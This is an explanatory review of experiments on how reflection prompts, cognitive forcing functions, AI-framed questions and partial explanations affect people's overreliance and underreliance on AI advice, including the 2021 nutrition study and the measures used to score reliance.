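# Do Reflection Prompts and Fact-Checking Tools Help People Catch AI Errors? The Experimental Evidence

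## What overreliance is and how experiments measure it

Overreliance on artificial intelligence means following AI advice that is wrong. In a well-known example, lawyers in an American court filed a brief citing six cases that do not exist. A large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) had invented them, and the lawyers did not know. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* to argue that even skilled professionals make this mistake, especially when they have little time to check.

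Overreliance in this sense is a behavior, so an experimenter can observe it directly. It is distinct from trust. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still decides that the adviser's suggestion is the best option.

The opposite mistake, underreliance, is rejecting AI advice that is right and would have helped. Appropriate reliance means following good advice and rejecting bad advice. Researchers have to measure overreliance and underreliance together, since anyone can eliminate overreliance by ignoring the AI altogether. Error detection is the narrower skill of recognising that a particular output is wrong, whether or not the person can correct it. For example, a lawyer may sense that a citation looks odd but leave it in after failing to find the correct one. A lawyer who ignores all AI output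 avoids the fake citation without detecting it. Calibration is how closely a person's confidence or trust matches how often the answer is right. Someone who feels 90% sure of answers that are right 60% of the time is badly calibrated.

These definitions grade each decision by its outcome, so they can count a sensible choice as overreliance. Suppose a person gets 60% of some kind of question right and the AI gets 99.999% right. Following the AI is plainly the sensible policy, but the outcome standard counts it as overreliance whenever the AI is wrong. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, takes this example from the researchers Fok and Weld and suggests that grading the policy may suit generative AI better. Most experiments still grade outcomes, but the objection has less force there because experimenters often arrange for the AI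 to be wrong about half the time.

### Making people think, or helping them check

Some interfaces try to make users think. A reflection prompt is a question or instruction, such as "What would make this answer wrong?", that asks users to examine the AI's output or their own reasoning. A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick acceptance more directly, for example by making users decide before they see the AI's advice or wait for it to appear.

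Other interfaces try to make checking easier through fact-checking interactions, which help users compare an AI claim with evidence such as a linked source or a retrieved passage. Passi and colleagues describe a user who asks for an accomplished Canadian singer and gets the answer "Johnny Cash". A reflection prompt will help only if the user already has some idea where Cash came from, but a note that Cash was American gives any user who reads it grounds to reject the answer.

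The case for making people think rests on dual-process theory, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised in his 2011 book *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The theory distinguishes fast thinking, which is automatic and relies on rules of thumb, from slow thinking, which is deliberate and goes step by step. People tend to avoid slow thinking because it takes effort. A user who has seen an AI get many answers right adopts the rule "the AI is usually right" and stops examining each answer. Cognitive forcing functions are interruptions that are supposed to restart slow thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment on these functions, explains them in these terms and found less overreliance with them than with plain explanations. People high in need for cognition, a personality measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, benefited more. But the theory does not imply that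 slow thinking always leads to the right answer. Without a database to look up a legal citation, a person can think hard about it and still not know whether it is correct.

### The usual experiment

Most experiments on reliance follow a procedure that psychologists call the judge–advisor system, with the participant as judge and the AI as advisor. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses a typical version. Participants read a profile of a person, made a prediction with two possible answers and rated their confidence on a seven-point scale. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation in ordinary language, and had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted to show they had read the explanation. Finally, they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again.

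To study how people respond to wrong advice, many researchers use seeded errors, which are mistakes they put into the AI's output on purpose. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, prepared both right and wrong advice for each question from a law-school admission test and randomly chose which one a participant saw. Schemmer and colleagues instead used genuine mistakes from a classifier that could tell real hotel reviews from fake ones 86% of the time. They chose the 16 reviews for each participant so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. This gives plenty of data on errors, but it also means that rejecting the AI's advice reduces participants' accuracy less than it would in ordinary use, where most of the advice may be right.

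Researchers randomly assign participants to the interface under test or to a control group, which sees the same questions and the same kind of advice without the added prompt, delay or source link. Bo and colleagues also paid participants a bonus for correct answers both before and after the advice, to give them a reason to try at each stage.

In a one-stage design, participants see the question and the advice together and answer once. The overreliance rate is the share of wrong advice that their answers match. These rates tend to be higher than in two-stage designs, partly because some participants would have made the same mistake without the AI, and a one-stage design cannot separate them from people whom the AI misled. Schemmer and colleagues therefore insist on recording a first answer before the advice appears. Researchers can then exclude trials on which the person and the AI agreed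 from the start. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that nobody can infer reliance from those trials.

The rest of the gap is a real difference in behaviour. Bo and colleagues argue that crowd workers who see the advice immediately have less incentive to engage with the question, which can artificially raise overreliance. People who have already decided are also less likely to follow wrong advice, according to earlier experiments cited in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024).

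But deciding before seeing the AI's answer is itself a cognitive forcing function. Even the control group in a two-stage experiment therefore receives one intervention, and the experiment measures only what a further prompt or tool adds. Which design is more realistic depends on the user. The two-stage design fits the student Bo and colleagues have in mind, who tries a problem and then checks with ChatGPT, while the one-stage design fits someone who pastes the problem straight into the chat window. It therefore makes little sense to rank interfaces by overreliance rates from different designs.

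### From answers to numbers

After removing trials in which the person initially agreed with the AI, the researcher sorts the rest by whether the person switched to the AI's answer and whether switching would have helped. Relative AI reliance (RLR) is the share of people who switched when switching would have helped. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share who did not switch when it would not have helped.

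RLR = cases where the person switched / all cases where switching would have helped

RSR = cases where the person kept their own answer / all cases where switching would not have helped

The overreliance rate is then 1 − RSR, and the underreliance rate is 1 − RLR. Schemmer and colleagues introduced these measures, and Bo and colleagues adapted them with a small change that matters on multiple-choice questions. If a participant picks B, the AI recommends C and the right answer is D, Bo and colleagues count a switch to C as overreliance, because the participant gained nothing by switching. Schemmer and colleagues leave the trial out, because their RSR covers only cases where the participant's first answer was right.

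Bo and colleagues combine the two rates in an appropriate reliance ratio:

Appropriate reliance ratio = RLR / (1 − RSR)

A ratio of 1 means people switch equally often whether or not switching helps, and a ratio above 1 means they follow helpful advice more often than unhelpful advice.

Signal detection theory offers another way to combine the rates. It separates how well someone can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs, and *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied it to advice-taking. For advice, sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well people tell good advice from bad. The response bias c measures their general tendency to accept or reject advice, with positive values for people who tend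 to reject it.

d′ = z(RLR) − z(1 − RSR)

c = −½ [z(RLR) + z(1 − RSR)]

The function z turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.2) is about −0.84. When d′ is 0, people follow good and bad advice at the same rate.

In a hypothetical experiment, participants answer 200 two-option questions on which their first answer differs from the AI's advice. The AI is right on 100 and wrong on 100. A designer then adds a warning to the interface and runs the test again with new participants.

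| Invented results | Plain interface | With the warning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed right advice (RLR) | 80% | 60% |
| Followed wrong advice (1 − RSR) | 40% | 20% |
| Appropriate reliance ratio | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| Response bias c | −0.29 | +0.29 |
| Right final answers | 140 of 200 | 140 of 200 |

The designer could truthfully announce that the warning halved overreliance, but people also rejected much more of the good advice. Their d′ is 1.09 with both interfaces (0.84 + 0.25 with the plain one and 0.25 + 0.84 with the warning), so they became no better at telling right advice from wrong, and only c changed. The ratio still rises from 2 to 3, so a higher ratio can reflect greater caution alone. If the AI had been right in 200 of these disagreements and wrong in 100, the warning would have lowered the number of right final answers from 220 to 200.

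A score that pools all trials can also mislead by rising merely because people follow the AI more, as long as most of its advice is right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to AI advice raised an overall appropriate-reliance score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice.

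One rate alone is easy to misread, as an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues with 200 participants shows. Their control group had an RSR of 71.9%, which they took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But the same participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, giving a d′ of about 0.04. They mostly kept their first answer whether the AI's advice was right or wrong. In the group that also saw which words had influenced the classifier, the RLR was 38.9% and the RSR 69.5%, for a d′ of about 0.23. This looks like a small but real gain in discrimination, though the difference in RLR between the groups was only borderline significant.

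Berger and colleagues found a similar reluctance across ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its advice in 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were weak at telling right advice from wrong and strongly favored their own view. Disagreements where the AI was right were also more common (21% of all cases) than those where it was wrong (13%), so an interface that only made these people more suspicious of the AI would probably have made them less accurate.

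Some of those datasets had no first answers, so Berger and colleagues estimated them. They treated the share of unaided participants who disagreed with the AI on a case as the maximum possible shift toward its advice, then calculated how much of that shift occurred in the advised group. The d′ measure assumes that the two underlying bell curves are equally wide. It also uses z, which is infinite for a rate of 0% or 100%. One person can easily produce such a rate on a handful of questions, so researchers with short experiments have to pool participants.

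Bo and colleagues measured calibration, which none of these formulas covers, by asking participants to rate their confidence on a five-point scale before and after the advice. They then compared how confidence changed after correct and wrong reliance decisions. Well-calibrated people should feel less confident after a wrong decision.

### How far studies differ in what they count

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, searched for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and kept 22 of 729 search results. Ten of the 22 take the "traditional" view, which compares the final answer with the AI's advice. Another ten use the measures of Schemmer and colleagues. The other two take a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence did good or harm.

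The definitions can label the same trial differently. If a person starts with a wrong answer, gets the same wrong answer from the AI and keeps it, that is overreliance under the traditional view, but Schemmer and colleagues would not count the trial. If the person starts with a wrong answer, gets correct advice and switches, that is appropriate reliance under the traditional view but "beneficial over-reliance" under the dominance view.

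Studies that use the same label may divide by different totals. The overreliance formula in the review's appendix divides the number of right answers that people changed to wrong ones by the number of trials in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. In the invented example above, that gives the plain interface an overreliance rate of 20%, whereas 1 − RSR gives 40%. The review lists four of the 22 studies as reporting overreliance but neither underreliance nor RLR, so those four give readers no direct measure of how much good advice people rejected.

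Twenty of the studies used a procedure with two or more stages, and four used a one-stage procedure; some used both. Twenty studies recruited novices, and seven simulated the AI.

In the review, seven studies found a positive influence on appropriate reliance, five found a negative one and six found no explicit effect. Cognitive forcing and second opinions were among the positive influences, while several kinds of explanation had no effect. The negative influences include task difficulty and a poor first impression of the AI, which are more circumstances than design choices, so these counts are a poor guide to how often an interface backfires. The positive results also need care, because *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites cognitive forcing functions as an example of an intervention that reduces overreliance but increases underreliance. A study that measured only overreliance would have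 counted the invented warning as a success.

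## Deciding first, waiting, or asking for the advice: the 2021 nutrition experiment

AI researchers took the idea of cognitive forcing from medicine. In *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003), Pat Croskerry argued that thinking errors underlie most wrong diagnoses in emergency departments, and that doctors can learn to catch them. The paper's strategies are mental habits that doctors learn in training and must remember to use. Checklists, pauses and requests to rule out an alternative rely less on memory because they come at the moment of decision.

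The medical evidence was mixed. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, reviewed the research and found consistent benefits from cognitive forcing and guided reflection. But O’Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, found no benefit in a randomised trial. They gave doctors and medical students ten tricky cases, and half of the participants also had to complete an on-screen checklist, with questions including whether they were sure and what the worst case would be. The checklist group solved 2.8 cases on average, compared with 3.1 in the other group. Only 76 of the 300 recruits gave usable answers, well short of the planned 168 or so, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit. Doctors who tried the checklist in interviews liked it, but it did not measurably slow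 participants down in the trial, and the researchers wondered whether people had simply clicked through it.

### The task and the five interfaces

In *To Trust or to Think*, Zana Buçinca, Maja Barbara Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested forcing functions on people taking advice from an AI. They chose nutrition because they wanted a task that needed no expert knowledge. Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to reduce its carbohydrates. They first picked an ingredient to remove and then a replacement, each from its own list of about ten. The replacement had to be low in carbohydrates and similar in flavor.

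Every meal had one ingredient with far more carbohydrates than the rest, so the first step had a clear right answer. The second step, choosing a replacement, was much harder. The researchers ranked the possible replacements by the harmonic mean of flavor similarity and carbohydrate reduction, an average that stays low if either number is low, and counted only the top-ranked one as right. They measured flavor similarity with a database of flavor molecules, dividing the number of molecules two ingredients share by the number found in at least one of them. Random guessing would get the ingredient right about 10% of the time and the whole answer about 1% of the time.

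The AI was a simulation, which let the researchers control its mistakes. It was right on 75% of the questions. On the others, it overlooked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which was a low-carbohydrate food. The advice came with a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, so people could catch the mistake by comparing the list with the photo. For a hypothetical plate of chicken, rice and broccoli, the list might leave out the rice.

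Two interfaces showed the advice straight away. The "explanation" interface offered four replacements, each with its estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavor similarity. The "uncertainty" interface also showed the AI's confidence as a percentage when that confidence was low.

The other three interfaces combined the same explanation with a forcing function:

- In "on demand", the advice stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button to see it. Buçinca and colleagues considered this a light form of forcing. They expected people to pay more attention to an explanation they had asked for, and earlier research had found that unrequested advice can provoke resistance.
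- In "update", participants first answered without help. They then saw the advice and could change their answer. The researchers hoped that a disagreement would make people curious about the AI's reasons.
- In "wait", the message "AI is processing the image" appeared for 30 seconds before the advice did. This gave participants time to form their own idea and then check whether the explanation supported it.

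Another condition had no AI at all, only the photo and the two menus.

Later accounts sometimes get these designs wrong. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI’s Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, a news article, describes them as a checklist, or a timer that stops users from answering too quickly. The experiment had no checklist, and its 30-second delay held back the AI's advice. Since 2021, the term "cognitive forcing" has also come to cover partial explanations and questions about an AI's plan, so when someone reports that it worked, it helps to check what users had to do.

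The participants were American adults on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work, and the best performer in each of the three recruitment batches got another $3. Each person answered two blocks of 13 questions, with a different interface in each block. The first question in a block was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the remaining twelve. The researchers recruited 260 people and excluded 49 who, on more than 55% of the questions, tried to remove an ingredient that was not on the plate. They also excluded 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper does not report, leaving 199 participants.

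### What happened when the AI was wrong

The paper pools the two interfaces that showed the advice immediately and compares them with the three forcing designs, also pooled.

| | No AI | Explanations | Forcing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **When the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Picked another wrong ingredient | – | 27% | 26% |
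| Whole answer right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| Whole answer matched the AI's | – | 30% | 26% |
| **On all questions** | | | |
| Picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Whole answer right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

People without an AI found the right ingredient about half the time, but people who saw wrong advice with an explanation found it only 8% of the time. Forcing functions raised this to 27%, a statistically significant gain that recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points lost, but participants still did much worse than those without an AI.

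Overreliance on the choice of ingredient also fell significantly, from 64% to 48%. The share of people who picked some other wrong ingredient barely changed, so almost all of the fall in overreliance was matched by a rise in correct answers. That makes sense for this kind of error, since anyone who notices that the AI has missed the rice also knows which ingredient to remove.

On the whole two-part answer, forcing raised the share of correct answers from 3% to 9%, but the fall in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not significant. The scoring partly explains this. Participants who removed the ingredient that the AI wrongly named, but chose a different replacement from the AI's, were counted as making their own error rather than overrelying, even though they had repeated the AI's main mistake. Subtracting the rates in the table suggests that about 34% of answers with explanations were of this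 kind, and about 22% with forcing.

Participants who found the right ingredient also had no help from the AI in choosing a replacement, because its explanation covered replacements for the wrong food. In all three columns, only about a third of these participants chose the best replacement.

### Why the overall scores did not improve

Buçinca and colleagues had predicted that fewer errors when the AI's advice was wrong would lead to better decisions overall, but forcing and explanations gave nearly identical scores across all the questions. Both kinds of AI interface beat having no AI.

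The AI was wrong on only a quarter of the questions, so a 19-point gain on those adds less than 5 points to overall accuracy. Forcing also seems to have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. In those cases, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with explanations and about 67% with forcing, according to a rough calculation from the rounded averages for all questions and for wrong advice. A 5-point loss on three quarters of the questions cancels most of the gain on the remaining quarter, though a difference of 5 points could be due to chance.

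Failing to use good advice lowered scores more than relying on bad advice in this experiment. Anyone who copied the AI's top suggestion every time would have got 75% of the whole answers right, whereas participants with explanations got 35%. Some of them may have preferred another of the four replacements, which the scoring counted as wrong. But even on the ingredient alone, they were wrong in about 28% of the cases where the AI had named the right one, which lowered their total score by about 21 points. Doing worse than the no-AI group on the wrong-advice questions lowered it by only about 10 points, so an interface designed only to reduce overreliance would have addressed the smaller loss.

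It is also unclear whether forcing made people examine the advice more carefully or just use their own judgment more often. A participant in the on-demand design who never clicked the button would avoid overreliance without detecting any errors, and one in the update design could keep the first answer out of habit. The results are compatible with this second explanation. If people with a forcing function had copied the AI 45% of the time and otherwise done as well as the no-AI group, they would have found the right ingredient in 27% of the wrong-advice cases and about 67% of the right-advice cases, which is what the results show or imply. This does not settle the question, and the same calculation fails for the explanation interfaces, where people did worse than any mix of copying and unaided judgment would predict. But if forcing only makes people rely more on their own judgment, it will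 help only where they are reasonably good at the task without the AI.

The experiment cannot show which forcing function is best. The three designs did not differ significantly on any measure, and the paper reports only their pooled results. The experiment was unlikely to detect differences between them, because the comparison of forcing with explanations rests on 663 decisions in which the AI was wrong, or roughly 130 for each of the five interfaces. The pooled averages could be the same whether all three designs helped equally or one produced most of the improvement. The experiment therefore does not prove that a 30-second wait reduces overreliance, or that deciding first does.

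### Whether people liked it, and who benefited

After each block, participants rated the system on five-point scales. Buçinca and colleagues report that the designs that reduced overreliance most were also the ones people liked and trusted least. The averages only weakly support this trade-off. Trust averaged 3.72 with the forcing designs and 3.91 with explanations, and willingness to use the system often averaged 3.62 and 3.78, but neither difference was significant. Participants did find the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 against 2.64), but no more difficult. Communications of the ACM overstates the result by reporting that participants disliked the interventions. The interventions' average rating was above the middle of the scale and well above the 3.13 for working without an AI.

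The evidence for a trade-off is mainly correlational. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who trusted or preferred a system more tended to do worse, and people who found the task harder tended to be better at finding the right ingredient. But participants gave these ratings after answering the questions. Someone who had noticed the AI overlooking obvious foods would have avoided its errors and then given it a low score for trust. The low rating would then be a result of good error detection, and a designer would have no reason to try to raise it.

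The researchers also checked whether forcing helped some people more than others. They worried that it would help everyone but help those already ahead the most, which public health researchers call intervention-generated inequality. Participants answered four questions on need for cognition, and the researchers split them at the median into high and low groups. The high group got 44% of whole answers right, compared with 23% in the low group.

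| When the AI was wrong | High need for cognition: explanations → forcing | Low need for cognition: explanations → forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Picked the right ingredient | 8% → 29% (significant) | 9% → 26% (significant) |
| Picked the AI's wrong ingredient | 77% → 57% (significant) | 50% → 37% (not significant) |
| Whole answer right | 2% → 11% (significant) | 3% → 6% (not significant) |

Both groups got better at finding the right ingredient, and by similar amounts. Only the high group improved significantly on the whole answer, and only its overreliance fell significantly. The paper concludes that forcing benefited this group more, but a result can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the true effect is the same in both. Overreliance fell by 20 points in the high group and 13 in the other, and each of the underlying rates has a standard error of 5 or 6 points,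 so chance could easily produce that 7-point gap. The evidence for unequal benefits is a bit better on the whole answer. Neither group's score across all questions changed significantly.

With plain explanations, people who enjoy thinking followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient more often than people who do not (77% against 50%). This does not fit well with the idea that people overrely on AI because they are reluctant to think. The people who do not enjoy thinking still did no better overall, because they made many more mistakes of their own (38% against 16%). One possible explanation is that people who enjoy thinking paid closer attention to the advice and so were more exposed to its errors, while some of the others answered carelessly. A low overreliance rate can result from inattention as well as vigilance.

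The ratings also differed unexpectedly by need for cognition. In the high group, trust was significantly lower with forcing functions (3.56) than with explanations (3.89), as was preference (3.44 versus 3.75). In the low group, trust stayed at 3.93 and preference did not change significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who enjoy effortful thinking less might therefore accept and benefit from stricter forcing functions, though the study did not test any.

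### Pausing only when trust is high

Since users may abandon software that keeps slowing them down, Buçinca and colleagues also proposed saving forcing functions for the decisions where they are most likely to help. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tried a version that adapts to the user's current trust in the AI. They started from the idea that trust affects how likely people are to follow advice, whether or not it is right. Doctors who diagnosed patients from written symptoms accepted 26% of a simulated AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

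To test pauses, Srinivasan and Thomason gave people with university degrees 30 science questions from school exams, each with two possible answers. People got 67% of such questions right on their own, and the simulated AI was right 71% of the time. Participants answered each question before and after seeing the AI's answer and its stated confidence, then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

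The experiment had four conditions with 30 people in each. In one, whenever trust was above 8, participants had to wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer before making their final choice. In another, whenever trust was below 5, an "AI is thinking..." message appeared for 10 seconds before the AI's answer. A third used both delays, and the control used neither.

The forced pause when trust was high reduced inappropriate reliance (a score that combines overreliance and underreliance) and improved final accuracy. The "thinking" message when trust was low had little effect on either. Srinivasan and Thomason report the direction of these effects in their text, but not the size. The evidence is probably thin, because only disagreements at moments of very high or low trust count, and few people have many of those. In their related experiments with explanations, most conditions had fewer than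 ten people with at least three such usable cases.

The two delays differed in purpose and in how much users trusted the AI when they appeared, as well as in timing, so the results don't establish that a delay works after the advice and fails before it. The pause after the advice was meant to keep users who trusted the AI from accepting bad advice. The message before the advice was meant to persuade distrustful users that the AI had thought harder, which it had not. Nobody tested a pause after the advice at low trust or a message before it at high trust.

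The failure of the message does not contradict the 2021 result either. In the nutrition experiment, waiting before the advice gave people a chance to form their own view. Participants in the later experiment had already committed to an answer, after a required 10-second wait, so a further delay before the advice could add little. Because everyone in that experiment decided first, the benefit of the forced pause was in addition to any benefit from deciding first.

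Unlike a pause, a counter-explanation gives the user new information, in the form of a short text on why the AI's answer might be wrong. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried showing these to highly trusting users. Across science questions and medical diagnoses, this reduced overreliance at high trust by 10% to 23% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. Showing counter-explanations on every question worked less well. When the AI was overconfident, highly trusting users who always saw them did worse than users who never did, perhaps because people stop reading warnings that appear every time.

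A further test replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. Users got counter-explanations when their trust was high and supporting explanations when it was low. Overreliance at high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance at low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%. Accuracy at those moments rose from 58.4% to 67.8%. Unlike the 2021 forcing functions, this approach reduced both overreliance and underreliance, each when it was most likely.

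Putting it into everyday software would be harder, because the interface needs a measure of how much the user trusts the AI. In these experiments, people reported their trust after every question, just after learning the right answer. Reporting it did not seem to change their behavior, but few people would tolerate being asked all day, and most real decisions don't come with a correct answer to check against. Srinivasan and Thomason tried instead to estimate trust from the record of the interaction, such as how often the AI had recently been right. Their best method's estimates correlated at 0.51 with reported trust, and none of the methods could reliably identify the moments of very high or very low trust when a pause or an explanation should appear.

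## Explanations phrased as questions or left incomplete

The forcing functions in the nutrition experiment changed when people saw the AI's explanation, or whether they had to ask for it, but not its content. Other researchers have rewritten the explanation so that users have to finish the reasoning. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, turned explanations into questions, a method they call AI-framed questioning. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested explanations with parts left out.

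### One flaw, stated or asked

Danry and colleagues gave 204 people statements on socially divisive topics and asked whether each was logically valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from the reasons offered for it. Validity is separate from truth, so "All birds can fly and penguins are birds, so penguins can fly" is a valid argument even though its conclusion is false.

In one condition, participants judged the statements without help. In another, they saw an AI's recommendation and the reason for it (a causal explanation). In the third, the AI turned the relevant information into a question.

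Microsoft's design guidance page *AI-framed questioning* shows one of the items. The item is a statement that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, with the evidence that Britain eventually repealed its 2010 Equality Bill. The AI responds with a question: if one British bill did not lead to equality of opportunity, does it follow that other government actions can't either? An ordinary explanation of the same flaw might be that the statement is invalid because it generalizes from a single case.

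People were better at recognising logically flawed statements when given the questions than when given the explanations or no help. The difference was statistically significant, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be small.

### An AI that was never wrong

The AI in this experiment was always correct, so anyone who copied its recommendations in the explanation condition would have had a perfect score. People's mistakes there came from failing to use good advice, which is much closer to underreliance than to overreliance. The experiment suggests that people make better use of correct help when it is phrased as a question, but it can't show whether questions protect people from incorrect help, because the AI never gave any.

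Participants in the study looked for errors in statements that did not come from the AI, and the AI helping them was perfectly reliable. Some accounts of the study nonetheless suggest that the technique could help people deal with an AI's own errors. Microsoft presents it as a possible way to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them with their actual users. Heikkilä's news article, *A chatbot that asks questions could help you spot when it makes no sense*, presents the study as a possible way around chatbots' false claims and inconsistent logic.

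Questions written by a real AI will sometimes contain mistakes. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Reflection and Forward-Looking Reasoning With Data-Driven Questions*, had a language model write questions for doctors about a medical decision-support system's predictions. A small number of the questions mentioned things that were not in the patient data, such as hemoglobin levels. It is hard to guess whether a mistaken question does more harm than a mistaken explanation. People can answer a question about a supposed flaw by deciding that there is no flaw, but they may be less suspicious of a question because it does not look like advice.

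An experiment with wrong advice could settle this. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used logic questions from a law-school admission test and kept the AI's accuracy at 60%, so researchers can compare how often people agree with right answers and how often they recover from wrong ones. Participants saw the AI's answer alone or with a language model's explanation, an expert's explanation, or a probability for each option. Adding a fifth group that saw explanations phrased as questions would provide the test that Danry and colleagues' experiment lacks.

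### Why a question might work

MIT Media Lab's project page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, calls the questions "AI-supported self-explanations". The idea is that people think harder about a reason when they have to work it out themselves. Fischer and colleagues similarly argue that because a question does not supply an answer, people have to form their own judgment, and may notice their assumptions as they do.

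The question about the Equality Bill, though, gives away nearly as much as the explanation would. Its wording strongly suggests that the answer is no, and it points to the exact step where the argument fails. Later systems ask leading questions like this deliberately. *Critical Inker* (2026), a writing assistant, uses one prompt to have a language model list the logical flaws in an essay and another to have it ask questions that will make the writer notice them.

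Another possible reason is that people resist being told they are wrong, especially about politics. Someone who believes that governments can't create equal opportunity may reject a machine's claim that an argument for that belief is invalid, but may accept the same point after reaching it alone. This resistance would help explain why people made poor use of explanations from an AI that was always right. If it is the main reason, questions should help less on subjects that people don't feel strongly about, such as whether a spreadsheet formula covers the right rows.

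The questions may also have made people more suspicious in general, because "Does it follow that...?" sounds like a hint that it doesn't. MIT Media Lab reports the gain in accuracy for logically invalid statements, and people can improve on those by calling more statements invalid. If they also rejected more valid statements, the questions might have changed only their response bias, as with the invented warning, and not their ability to tell valid statements from invalid ones.

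An experiment could separate these explanations by showing some participants the same general question every time, such as "Does the conclusion follow from the evidence?" This would prompt people to think without telling them where to look. If it worked as well as the AI's tailored questions, the benefit would probably come from thinking or from suspicion, and the results on valid statements would distinguish the two. If it worked much less well, the benefit would come mostly from the AI pointing to the flaw.

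### What a question about logic leaves out

The task suited questions unusually well because the statements were short and people could find a logical flaw using only what was on the screen. In a long chatbot answer, they would first have to find the sentence with the problem. If the problem was a false fact, they might reason correctly and still miss it, like a user who doesn't know that Johnny Cash was American.

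The Equality Bill item contains this kind of error in its false claim that Britain repealed the bill. Parliament passed it as the Equality Act 2010, which is still in force. The AI's question is only about the inference from one bill to all government action, so a participant could answer it correctly, reject the argument and still believe that the bill was repealed.

According to MIT Media Lab, the questions did increase people's desire to verify information with additional sources, which might help with false facts. A quick search would have exposed the false claim about the repeal. But people who say they want more information may not look for it, and they often have neither the time nor a good source.

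Questions may also be less useful to people who know the subject well. Fischer and colleagues built a prototype that showed five questions next to predictions of how well different treatments for chronic low back pain would work. One asked whether it mattered that the patient was 47, close to a warning threshold of 50. Another asked when the patient's earlier operation took place and which part of the spine it was on.

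They showed it to six spine specialists, who generally felt that the questions would not help them much to reflect on their decisions. The questions covered either things they would consider anyway, such as previous surgery, or things they thought less important, such as the patient's age. The specialists did see some value in reminders when a doctor is less focused, such as at the end of the day. They also thought that questions could teach less experienced doctors how the system works. For example, the system takes earlier operations into account, but a doctor might reasonably disregard one from 20 years ago.

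The specialists' comments suggest that a useful question fits the case, raises something outside the doctor's usual reasoning and has an answer the doctor can act on. It also has to come at the right time and not demand too much. These are opinions from interviews, and the researchers did not measure whether the questions changed any decisions. The first two requirements are hard for a designer to meet because what lies outside someone's usual reasoning depends on the person, and a novice may need a question that a specialist finds obvious.

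### Leaving out part of the explanation

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested a more literal version of leaving work for the user. It reports two studies with participants from Prolific, a research recruitment website. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a weighted graph, a network of points joined by numbered lines. The shortest path is the route whose numbers have the smallest total. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts.

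In both studies, participants saw an AI's suggested solution, which was sometimes wrong. It came with no explanation, a full explanation or a partial one. The partial explanation was meant as a cognitive forcing function, since people would have to engage with the problem to fill in the rest.

People followed wrong suggestions less often with partial explanations than with none, and least often with full explanations. These results fit a simple account in which explanations gave people something to check the suggestion against, and partial explanations gave them less than full ones. They fit less well with the claim that leaving work for the user reduces overreliance, because suggestions with no explanation left users all of the work and produced the most overreliance.

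The graph task shows how this could happen. Suppose an AI recommends a route with a total of 10 and misses another with a total of 9. A full explanation might show the sums for both routes, with an error that makes the second total 11. A user who checks the addition will find the mistake. A partial explanation might show only the first sum, which is correct, so the user would have to find the other route and add it up. With no explanation, the user has to do everything, and it is tempting to accept the suggestion.

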